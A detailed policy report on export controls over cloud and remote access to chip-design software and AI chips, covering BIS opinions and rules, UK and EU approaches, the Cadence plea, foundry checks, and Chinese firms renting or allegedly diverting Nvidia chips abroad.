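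If the company also wants the Dublin server to simulate the chip, the server normally has to decrypt the design first. If the cloud provider holds the key for this purpose, a third party has the means of decryption, so the second condition is not met and the upload is an export to Ireland. The rule is therefore much more useful for storage and backup than for computing.

### What a barred buyer could still do

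Together, these positions meant that a foreign customer who could not get a licence to buy a computer or program could often lawfully use it remotely. The 2014 opinion is the clearest case, because it allowed governments to run encryption programs that a seller could not have sent them without a licence. The same reasoning covered hosted chip-design tools and, from 2022, advanced AI chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to receive the chips. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that such a company could generally use them remotely if they were in the United States or in any other country where the buyer needed no licence.

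In the preamble to the 2016 rule, BIS wrote that the EAR "do not control services as such", with two exceptions: the restriction on weapons work that it had mentioned in 2009, and a ban on servicing an item in connection with a violation of the EAR.

This was a reasonable reading of regulations that apply to items, though many people came to call it a loophole. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with allowing the software-as-a-service industry to grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat every customer's login as a possible export. A customer who rents a machine also cannot resell it, take it apart or keep using it after the provider closes the account. If the government's main worry is that a buyer will copy a product or pass it on, hosting reduces that risk.

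The argument is weaker for computers, since the government restricts powerful computers mainly because of what people can calculate with them. A weapons designer who needs one large simulation gets the same answer from a rented machine as from a purchased one. BIS had recognized this risk when it limited remote use under License Exception APP. It dropped the limit for clouds because nobody could apply it to shared machines.

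A large industry also relied on opinions that were narrow. BIS warned the 2009 applicant that any change in the facts might change the result, and Latham & Watkins note that BIS never meant the letters to be a complete set of rules. The letters did not prevent BIS from writing a new control, and its rule of 19 November 2026 narrows the old position by requiring a licence for some sales of advanced chips to data centers that serve companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

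### Britain looks at where people are

Britain's Export Control Joint Unit updated its guidance, *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, in March 2021. Under this guidance, a transfer starts where the person who sends the technology or makes it available is located and ends where the intended recipient is located, regardless of where the server is. A company in Manchester can store a controlled file on a server in Singapore without a licence if only people in the United Kingdom open it. If an engineer in Singapore opens it, the company needs a licence for Singapore, even if the server is in Manchester.

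Under the rule, an employee who reads her own company's controlled file while abroad on business has transferred it to the country she is visiting, which requires a licence even if she shows it to nobody. The company must also get its licence before it grants access. If colleagues abroad have access to a shared folder, the company needs the licence before anyone saves a controlled file there.

Encryption plays a different role in Britain than in the United States. British exporters need a licence for a controlled transfer whether or not they encrypt it. The guidance recommends encryption to keep out unintended readers but, as Baker McKenzie (2021) point out, does not require it. If safeguards prevent a foreign administrator from opening a file, that administrator is not an intended recipient, so the company does not need a licence to cover that administrator.

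The two systems give different answers for the same controlled design file:

| What the company does | Company in the United States | Company in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Saves an unencrypted copy in Ireland that only staff at home can open | Export to Ireland | No licensable transfer |
| Sends an encrypted copy and the key to a supplier in India | Needs a licence if the readable file would | Needs a licence |
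| Shows the file to a Chinese colleague at its home office | Deemed export to China | No licence, unless the technology is for weapons of mass destruction abroad |
| Lets an employee open the file on a trip abroad | A standing exception for travelling staff may apply | Needs a licence |

British guidance explicitly makes the owner of the technology, not the service provider, responsible for compliance, a question that divided American commentators in 2011. The owner remains responsible even if it lets the provider decide who gets access. The transfer needs a licence if the provider's staff abroad will intentionally see the technology, so owners have to find out where a provider's help desk and administrators work. The guidance also advises owners to write each party's responsibilities into the contract.

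The British approach fits cloud storage better than the American one, because a customer usually knows where its staff are but may not know where its data is stored. But it still controls technology that somebody reads or downloads, so a foreign customer who rents a British server to run calculations, without obtaining controlled technology, does not clearly receive a transfer under this approach either.

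### The European Union and hosted spyware

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, still counts electronic transfers out of the EU as exports. Its definition also includes "making available" software or technology in electronic form to people outside the EU's customs territory. A file that a customer in Brazil can download from a server in France clearly meets this definition. Hosted software is a harder case, because the phrase could cover letting someone outside the EU run a program, or it could apply only when that person can obtain a copy. National authorities issue the licences, so they also have to decide such cases.

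The difference matters for spyware, which secretly monitors a phone or computer. A vendor could keep the software that controls the spyware on its own servers and give a foreign police force a login. Under the reasoning in BIS's 2014 opinion, the police would not receive any software, although the vendor's system would still have to place a program on the target's phone.

SIPRI's *Export Controls and Spyware* counted 188 companies in 31 countries that make spyware and other surveillance tools, with 51 percent of the companies in Europe. Four years or more after the EU adopted its regulation, SIPRI recommended that the EU examine whether vendors are offering such tools as hosted services and how member states regulate this. It also noted that controlling intangible transfers takes skills such as digital forensics, which licensing authorities in smaller countries may not have.

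## Chip-design software and cloud-based design, 2020 to 2026

The hosted programs that matter most for AI are those engineers use to design chips. Three vendors dominate this electronic design automation (EDA) software: the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, an American subsidiary of a German company. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova 2025) gives estimates of their combined world market share ranging from 70 to 78 percent. EDA sales were only about $16 billion in 2023, but nobody can design an advanced chip without the software.

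### How engineers design an AI chip

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to design an AI chip and have it made in Taiwan by a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The project may occupy hundreds of engineers for several years. Reinsch and Junusova cite a projected design cost of $725 million for a chip on the 2-nanometer process, which is among the newest.

The engineers start with the architecture, deciding how many computing units the chip will have, how much memory it needs and how data will move between them. They also decide which parts to license rather than design themselves. Companies such as Arm, Synopsys and Cadence sell ready-made designs, called IP blocks, for processors, memory controllers and connections to other chips. Reused blocks, some licensed and some from a company's own earlier chips, make up more than half of many complex chips.

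Next, the engineers describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog, which looks like a programming language. This register transfer level (RTL) code specifies how data move between the chip's small storage elements and which logical operations change them on the way. The engineers then run the code in a simulator to find mistakes before any hardware is made.

A synthesis program then turns the RTL code into a network of logic gates, the elementary circuits that combine ones and zeros. From here on, the design depends on a particular factory, or foundry. The foundry supplies a process design kit, which is a library of components and specifications for the transistors it can make, and the EDA vendor builds the kit into its software. Richardson and Aarne estimate in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls* that foundries update these kits about once a month on average. Foundries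 generally support only the latest version, so a designer who stops receiving updates soon has trouble producing a file that the foundry will accept.

Layout software sets the exact position of each component and draws the metal wires that connect them. It also plans the power supply and the network that carries the clock signal across the chip. Throughout the project, other programs check that the layout matches the circuit, that signals arrive on time and that the foundry can print the shapes. For large designs, companies also use special hardware that runs the design much faster than a software simulator can.

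The result is a layout file, usually in GDSII format. The foundry uses this file to make photomasks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit onto silicon.

| Step | Tools and inputs | What a vendor can host | What can cross a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Modeling software, licensed blocks | The modeling software | The blocks and their documentation |
| Hardware description | Code editor, simulator | The simulator | RTL code, if the server is abroad |
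| Synthesis | Synthesis program, process design kit | The program with the kit installed | The kit, on its way to the designer or the host |
| Layout | Placement and routing programs, process design kit | The programs with the kit installed | Commands and images, or the program and its key if the customer installs it |
| Verification | Checking programs, special hardware | The programs and remote use of the hardware | Test results, or the hardware itself |
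| Handover | Layout file | Storage | The file, on its way to the foundry |

Richardson and Aarne found that all three large vendors offered hosted tools, though most customers still downloaded the software. Each downloaded update is a further export, whereas a hosted customer receives no copy of the program. But the licensed blocks and the process design kit contain technical information. If that information is subject to the EAR, those rules can apply once the engineer can read or download it, wherever the program runs.

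American law may also apply to the finished layout file, even though the Shenzhen company sends it straight to Taiwan. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance on advanced Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that anyone who deals with such chips should verify that the designer had authorization to transfer "production technology" to the foundry. On this view, a Chinese designer can need an American licence to send design data to a foundry, presumably because it used American software to produce the data.

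### The 2022 control on software for gate-all-around transistors

The control list covers much EDA software only under a general entry, 3D991, or not at all. Vendors can usually send this software to a Chinese customer without a licence unless the customer or the intended use is specially restricted. In August 2022, BIS created a stricter entry, ECCN 3D006, for software used to design one new kind of transistor.

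A transistor is a switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. In the FinFET design that chipmakers adopted in the 2010s, the gate wraps around three sides of the channel that carries the current. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which gives better control of the current at very small sizes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) describes the structure as key to manufacturing processes of 3 nanometers and below. It also mentions military uses, such as radiation-resistant satellite chips.

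A program falls under 3D006 if it is "specially designed" for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors and also specially designed to take a design from RTL to GDSII or to optimize power or timing rules. The entry applies whether or not the vendor supplies a foundry's process design kit with the program. It took effect on 14 October 2022. According to Reinsch and Junusova, exporters need a licence for about 150 countries, including China.

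The control came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agreed by consensus in December 2021 to cover this software. Russia, as a member, could have blocked the decision, and CSIS finds it unclear why Russia did not. The decision was also unusual because Wassenaar had mostly controlled software as an accessory to controlled hardware. CSIS regards it as a step towards controlling intangible goods in their own right.

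#### General-purpose tools

The term "specially designed" is difficult to apply to EDA software. A program that places components and draws wires works for many kinds of transistor, and much of the information about a particular kind comes from the foundry's kit. BIS acknowledged that vendors do not sort their products by transistor type and that the test could be "difficult to ascertain" without proprietary information. It delayed the entry by 60 days and asked the industry which features are particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits.

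Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens replied that the rule was unclear. They asked, for example, whether it covered a program that could design both kinds of circuit. The vendors then made versions without gate-all-around support and continued selling those to Chinese customers. Customers who had already downloaded the full software could keep using it, but without updates or technical support.

These reduced versions fall outside 3D006, but an engineer can still use them to design a chip in the class of Nvidia's H100, which uses FinFET transistors. The entry affects China's access to the next generation of chips much more than its ability to design AI chips at all.

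#### Hosted tools

The entry covers software and does not mention use over a network. Under BIS's 2014 opinion on hosted software, a vendor would therefore not need a licence under 3D006 to let a Chinese engineer use a gate-all-around design tool on a server in California, as long as no controlled code or information reached the engineer's computer.

Richardson and Aarne nonetheless discuss hosting as a way to strengthen the controls. A vendor that runs the software itself can check customers' identities and see whether several companies are sharing an account or an account is used heavily from China. They consider this most practical for gate-all-around tools because, when they wrote, few companies were designing such chips and Samsung was the only foundry making them. A semiconductor expert they interviewed warned that customers could still use false documents, intermediary companies and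 VPNs, which hide a user's location, so vendors would also need to audit customers on site.

Moving these tools to the cloud would therefore give vendors more information about their customers but weaken BIS's legal authority over the sales. For vendors to have that information and BIS to keep its authority, BIS would have to write a rule on who may use the software, because its rule on who may receive a copy would no longer be enough.

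### The licence letters of May 2025

BIS tried a much broader restriction in late May 2025, telling EDA vendors that they needed licences to export their tools to China. Instead of publishing a rule, it sent "is-informed" letters, which notify individual companies that certain exports require a licence. BIS can send these letters without asking for public comment. Cadence had received one in November 2021, but it concerned a single Chinese customer.

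In June, American and Chinese officials held trade talks in London. The United States agreed to lift the EDA restrictions, while China sped up its approvals of rare-earth exports. BIS withdrew the letters in early July. Given how often foundries update their design kits, a Chinese designer would have missed perhaps one or two updates, which is a minor problem in a project that lasts years.

Reinsch and Junusova argue that the episode did lasting harm to the policy because it showed that export controls had become "negotiable leverage". China could expect to trade concessions for relief from other controls, including limits on chipmaking machines. Chinese chip companies also learned that Washington could cut off their access to design software at any time, for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

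### How Cadence supplied a military university

On 28 July 2025, less than a month after BIS withdrew the letters, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Its customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List, its list of organizations that need special permission to receive American items, in February 2015. BIS believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

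Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to NUDT under an alias for the university, Central South CAD Center. The customer database listed the center's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, while 54 Deya Road is on the NUDT campus. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 sales and loans between 2015 and 2020.

| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value |
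|---|---|---|
| EDA hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million |
| EDA hardware and related software, lent | 22 | $9.9 million |
| EDA software, sold | 17 | $2.6 million |
| Licensed chip-design technology | 7 | $10.8 million |
| Total | 56 | $45.3 million |

(The press release, Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, gives the number as at least 59, but the criminal charge in Justice Department's *United States of America v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* also says at least 56.)

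Cadence employees installed hardware on the campus, and university staff downloaded software and chip-design technology from the company's website. The order classifies these items under low-level entries such as 3D991 or as EAR99, but Cadence still needed licences because of who the customer was.

Cadence's export control officer had emailed colleagues about the university's listing on the day it took effect. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". Some of the sales staff, who earned commissions, hid the customer's connection to the university from compliance staff.

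Cadence's legal team in the United States discovered the connection in September 2020, after the company began checking its customers more thoroughly in response to a change in BIS's rules on military customers. Cadence stopped selling to the center but then agreed to transfer the center's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer with close ties to the university. Between November 2020 and February 2021, it committed a separate violation by transferring software and design technology that it had reason to know it had originally exported illegally. The Commerce Department sent Cadence a subpoena in February 2021, according to *Top US Chip Design Software Maker Fined $140 Mil*, and Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium the following month.

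Cadence agreed to pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and more than $95 million in civil penalties. The Justice and Commerce departments credited part of each payment against the other, so the total came to just over $140 million, about three times the value of the goods. The Justice Department noted that Cadence had not voluntarily reported the violations to the department's National Security Division.

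The order also describes a second failure, in which the customers did not disguise their identities. Cadence had procedures for cutting off customers added to the Entity List, but gaps in its systems let Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron keep downloading software at various times between 2016 and 2021. Most of these downloads were useless without licence keys, which Cadence did not supply. An automatic block on the download site would have prevented them. The sales to NUDT were harder to stop because someone had to notice that the customer was using a false name. Cadence's own records contained evidence of this for five years.

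### Checking chips at the foundry

Every advanced design has to go to a foundry, whatever software the designer used and wherever that software ran. Since few foundries can make advanced AI chips, BIS can watch them more easily than it can watch thousands of software users. But a foundry also has to know what it is making and for whom.

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product as a warning sign if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use to read data quickly. A year later, a technical examination of Huawei's Ascend 910B suggested that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had probably made the chip. TSMC could lawfully make chips for some Chinese companies, such as Xiaomi, but not for Huawei. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that appeared to have acted as an intermediary. Both companies denied the allegations,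 according to Reinsch and Junusova.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its approach in January 2025 with the rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The agency had concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a chip just below the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

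A foundry could not reliably determine a chip's performance from the design file, because contracts may forbid it to analyze the file and the performance is difficult to work out even with permission. BIS therefore chose two measures that are easier to verify: the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package.

#### The presumption and how to rebut it

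The rule applies to logic chips, which process data, if the foundry uses a process of 16/14 nanometers or below or a non-planar transistor structure, such as FinFET or gate-all-around. When the foundry or a packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a data-center AI chip under 3A090.a. The exporter then has to follow all the rules for those chips, including any licence requirement for the destination, unless it can rebut the presumption. The 2025 rule offered these ways to do so:

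- **A trusted designer.** BIS approved 33 companies at the start, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers could count as "authorized" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, had no parent company in a D:5 country or Macau, and gave the foundry information about themselves to pass on to BIS.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** If the foundry packages the chip itself outside D:5 countries and Macau, it can attest that the product is below the transistor limit.
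- **Packaging by an approved company.** BIS listed 24 packaging companies that can make the same attestation.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, and it stays there for products with high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. For products without that memory, BIS raises the limit to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, which allows for ordinary chips becoming more complex.

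The foundry estimates the number of transistors instead of counting those in the customer's design. It multiplies the area of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit, by the number of transistors per square millimeter that its process can produce. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a die of 280 square millimeters has an approximate count of 28 billion, so the foundry can rebut the presumption if the package contains nothing else. If the package contains two of these dies, the count is 56 billion and the presumption stands. For comparison, an H100 has about 80 billion transistors.

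This method may overestimate the count for a chip that leaves much of its area empty, but a customer cannot lower the count by lying about the design. A large phone chip could exceed the limit without being an AI chip, and its maker would have to qualify as a trusted designer or comply with the rules for AI chips. The test also does not show who will eventually use a small chip. A buyer might connect many products that are each below the limit, although this would usually be less efficient than using larger AI chips.

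BIS originally planned to require authorized designers to apply for approval from April 2026, and to let them keep their status for only 180 days after applying. That month, a rule in the Federal Register moved the deadline to 31 December 2026.

#### The change in November 2026

Under the 2025 rule, a Chinese company could never become an approved or authorized designer, but it could still order a chip below the transistor limit. It needed only an attestation from the foundry or an approved packaging company.

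The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. It also extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster explain that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. These designers previously relied on the packaging attestations, so BIS has narrowed those routes.

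BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. It puts more weight on who designed a chip and less on its transistor count. That makes it harder for a company like Sophgo to place an order on someone else's behalf, but it may also subject a harmless phone or car chip to the rules for AI chips because its designer is in the wrong country. (The rule's main provisions concern data centers and their remote customers.)

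Checks at foreign foundries do little to control chips made in Chinese factories. If Huawei designs an AI chip with American software it already has and SMIC manufactures it in China, TSMC has no order to check. BIS can still declare the chip illegal to use, as its May 2025 guidance suggested, but it is far less able to stop production. Design software remains one of the few American inputs to these chips that the United States could withhold.

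### Would tighter controls on design tools work?

The main argument for tighter controls is that China cannot yet replace the American tools. Reinsch and Junusova report that Chinese products cover about 70 percent of EDA categories but do not form a complete set. Chinese companies spend about $270 million a year on EDA research, compared with $4.6 billion worldwide, and employ 4,500 of the industry's 43,000 specialists. Experts they cite expect China to need at least another decade to develop leading tools.

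Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor, had 6 percent of the Chinese market in 2024. It claims its tools support designs down to 7 nanometers, but Richardson and Aarne say it has a complete set only for 28 nanometers, a process that TSMC introduced in 2011. Empyrean compared replacing Synopsys and Cadence to asking carmakers "to build rockets". Huawei has developed its own tools, which it says can design chips at 14 nanometers and above.

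Frequent updates also make advanced EDA software harder to pirate than most programs. An industry committee estimated that 30 to 40 percent of EDA use involves pirated licences, but much of this involves simpler software. For advanced chips, a pirate would have to break the protection again after each update, and a foundry might notice a design made with an outdated design kit. A company as large as Huawei could perhaps manage this, though it would risk lawsuits in its foreign markets.

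Buying through intermediaries is easier. Reinsch and Junusova describe how the weapons maker Norinco bought through companies in Singapore and the British Virgin Islands, and how a subsidiary of a state electronics group bought through distributors in Hong Kong. Companies can also buy before a new control takes effect. Reinsch and Junusova report that Huawei acquired many EDA licences for a ten-year period, covering designs down to 7 nanometers. A new control would cut off updates to those copies but would not remove them.

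Richardson and Aarne doubt that EDA controls have achieved much by themselves. The US restrictions on ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, which analysts often cite as successes, also covered hardware. Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories as well as to new design software, and losing TSMC may explain most of the damage.

Reinsch and Junusova go further and argue that the controls help Chinese vendors. A Chinese chip company would normally choose Synopsys or Cadence over a weaker local product, but if it fears losing access, it has a reason to buy the local product, report its faults and help improve it. The Chinese government has added money through its national chip fund, which raised more than $47.5 billion in its third phase in 2024. Meanwhile, American vendors lose revenue they need for research, on which they spend more than 30 percent of their income. After BIS put Empyrean on the Entity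 List in December 2024, the state-owned China Electronics Corporation took control of the company, though it is uncertain whether this will improve Empyrean's products.

The market figures in their report give this argument limited support:

| Year | Chinese vendors' share of the Chinese EDA market | Three large vendors' share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.24% | |
| 2020 | 11.5% | |
| 2021 | | 90% |
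| 2022 | 12.5% | |
| 2023 | | about 80% |

The estimates come from different sources and do not fit together well. The Chinese vendors' 11.5 percent share in 2020 and the three large vendors' 90 percent share in 2021 add up to more than the whole market. The Chinese vendors' share nearly doubled between 2018 and 2020, before the gate-all-around control existed. The restrictions on ZTE and Huawei may have contributed, but so may subsidies, because China had been funding domestic EDA since the 1990s. The fall in the large vendors' share between 2021 and 2023 fits the CSIS argument better, but two estimates cannot show what caused it. None of these figures covers the period after the May 2025 letters, which may have given Chinese customers their strongest reason yet to switch. The government's target was for domestic vendors to hold 22 percent of the market by 2025, but Reinsch and Junusova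 cite a forecast of only 14 percent.

By contrast, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which concerns chipmaking equipment, found that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the modern controls and that China made the most progress in sectors without controls. Another CSIS paper, *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, describes an emerging consensus that controls have held China back in the short term but that their later effects are less certain. If the same is true of EDA, controls may speed up a substitution that China was already pursuing but still leave its chip designers with worse tools for years.

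That trade-off could favour a narrow, lasting control such as 3D006, because it withholds something China cannot soon replace and leaves most sales unaffected. A broad restriction that lasts five or six weeks is much harder to justify. Reinsch and Junusova rank substitution below a shortage of engineers and weak enforcement of existing controls as a threat to the American position in chip design.

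## Training on rented chips abroad, 2022 to 2026

A Chinese developer that cannot buy a leading AI chip, or get its own made, can still rent one in somebody else's data center. Renting became attractive in stages. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, but the rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed versions with slower links for the Chinese market. One, the H800, did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, so Chinese developers could still buy nearly what they wanted.

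In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the test for data exchange, which brought the H800 under control. It also extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. But an Indonesian or Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to anyone. BIS said these rules were meant to restrict China's ability to "purchase" advanced chips and to "manufacture" them, and a company that rents a chip does neither. The 2022 restrictions on supplies for supercomputers covered only supercomputers in China.

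Chinese chips were a poor substitute. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in his testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Feith, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, wants tighter controls, but he could also point to executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who had publicly named the shortage of chips as their main constraint. In December 2025, the US government agreed to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation older than the Blackwell chips that a Chinese company could rent in Indonesia. No H200s had arrived in China by April 2026.

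### One training run, step by step

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800 chips with 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants to train a model of the same size and rents a similar cluster in Malaysia from a cloud company that bought its American chips lawfully.

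| Step | What crosses the border | Position under the EAR before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Payment and account details | No item moves; the chips reached Malaysia earlier, as an export to the cloud company |
| Upload | Training text and the developer's own code, from China to Malaysia | Chinese-made files, generally outside the EAR |
| Training | Almost nothing | No item moves |
| Monitoring | Commands in one direction, progress figures and error messages in the other | No item moves, unless the provider's staff explain controlled technology |
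| Download | The weights, from Malaysia to China | A file made abroad that no control in force covered |

Under the contract, the provider gives the developer a password. This requires no licence because the password gives access only to a machine, not to controlled technology. The developer may sign through a subsidiary in Singapore, in which case the provider's records may show a Singaporean customer.

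The training text is the largest upload, at about 59 terabytes if each token takes four bytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 13 hours. The developer doesn't have to send the standard training software, because most of it is open source and the Malaysian machines can download it directly.

During training, each chip does part of the calculation and constantly exchanges results with the others over cables inside the building. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, which puts some of this traffic on outside networks. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other data it needs to resume after a failure. DeepSeek's main training stage took just under two months.

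The engineers can stay in Shanghai throughout. They watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text, and if it suddenly rises, they can return to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings. This takes a few lines of text at a time. The provider's staff may help with broken machines, but if they taught the customer unpublished methods for running such a cluster, they could be exporting technology, as BIS warned in its 2009 opinion on cloud computing.

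When training ends, the developer downloads the weights. At one byte per parameter, they fill 671 billion bytes, or about 0.67 terabytes:

671 billion bytes × 8 = 5.37 trillion bits

5.37 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 537 seconds, or about nine minutes

Storing each parameter in two bytes instead of one would double the transfer time. A full checkpoint might need 12 bytes per parameter, or about 8 terabytes, and take nearly two hours to send, but the developer needs one only to continue training elsewhere. Real connections are often slower than their rated speed, but even at a tenth of it, the one-byte weights would reach Shanghai in an hour and a half.

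The finished model is therefore about one-ninetieth the size of the text that went into it. To stop the transfer at the border, a government would first need a law against it, and would then have to find a short download among the ordinary traffic of a large data center. BIS's control-list entry for certain model weights might have provided that law in some cases, but BIS never enforced it. The chips were the only controlled American items in the process, and their export was complete before the developer became a customer. The provider had little reason under American law to refuse the job unless it knew it was assisting weapons work or dealing with someone under sanctions.

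### Reported rentals

The best-documented cases involve data centers outside both China and the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, collects several.

| Customer | Provider or place | Reported size | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | A data center in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | AI for finance and science |
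| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200 chips for $1.2 billion | Not given |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Data centers in Southeast Asia | No figure | Their latest large language models |

The INF Tech figures come from a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report. Tencent made its deal in December 2025. Tan also writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though that does not show that they obtained it. He stresses that the rentals were open and, as of May 2026, legal.

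The B200, part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, roughly 2.3 times that of an H100. By that measure, INF Tech had access to the equivalent of about 5,200 H100s and Tencent to about 34,000. Both clusters far exceed the combined TPP threshold of 12 million in BIS's November 2026 rule. Tencent's price works out to $80,000 per chip, or about $3 an hour if the contract provides three years of constant use.

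Tan considers INF Tech's cluster large enough to adapt a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too small to train a new one. That is fair if the comparison is with the largest American training runs of 2026, but the cluster is big enough to build a large model from scratch. DeepSeek trained V3, which came close to the best American models at its release, on 2,048 weaker chips. If INF Tech used its Blackwells as efficiently, it could repeat V3's main training stage in about three weeks.

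The Alibaba and ByteDance cases matter more because both companies make some of China's leading models. Tan writes that they seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they accessed remotely. He does not say how many chips or hours either company used.

A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia may own the chips it uses rather than rent them, and Feith describes how this could have happened. In January 2025, the Biden administration moved the restriction on Chinese subsidiaries abroad into a larger rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing that May. For about a year, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips, until BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence. A news report that a company is "using chips in Malaysia"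 could describe a rental or a purchase, which differ legally because a purchase involves the transfer of a controlled item.

### Megaspeed and the suspicion of smuggling

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips, according to National Public Radio's McQue (2026) in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Selling such access was generally lawful until November 2026. Megaspeed is also suspected of helping move the chips themselves into China, which is a crime if done willfully without a licence.

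The criminal investigation concerns the movement of chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement From Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates the first inquiry to 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

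On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in New York announced new charges in a case they had first brought in March, over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia technology (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The new defendant, Shuwei Shao, runs a Chinese electronics company. The other two, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, had ties to the American server maker Super Micro.

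Prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that server orders came from Megaspeed and from customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers to show inspectors after the real ones had left for China. Prosecutors also allege that Megaspeed helps get Nvidia's products into China while it "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press story.

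No court has tested these allegations at trial. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is a fugitive and Shao is not in American custody. But a broker charged in March pleaded guilty in October. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants and says its business is lawful. Nvidia's chief executive told lawmakers in early December that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke local law, but The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that the authorities had released Megaspeed's former chief executive because they had no basis to prosecute.

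On 23 November, without waiting for the courts, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), and did not mention rental. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would work, because BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such entries to chips made abroad with American technology. BIS replied that its existing rules already covered those chips and that shipping any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful. Either way, the listing restricts new shipments but does not remove chips Megaspeed already has.

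Another of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews. If so, BIS has listed an affiliate of one of the main reported users of foreign data centers. But BIS listed Apex for suspected diversion, and the listing would not make Alibaba's reported rentals unlawful.

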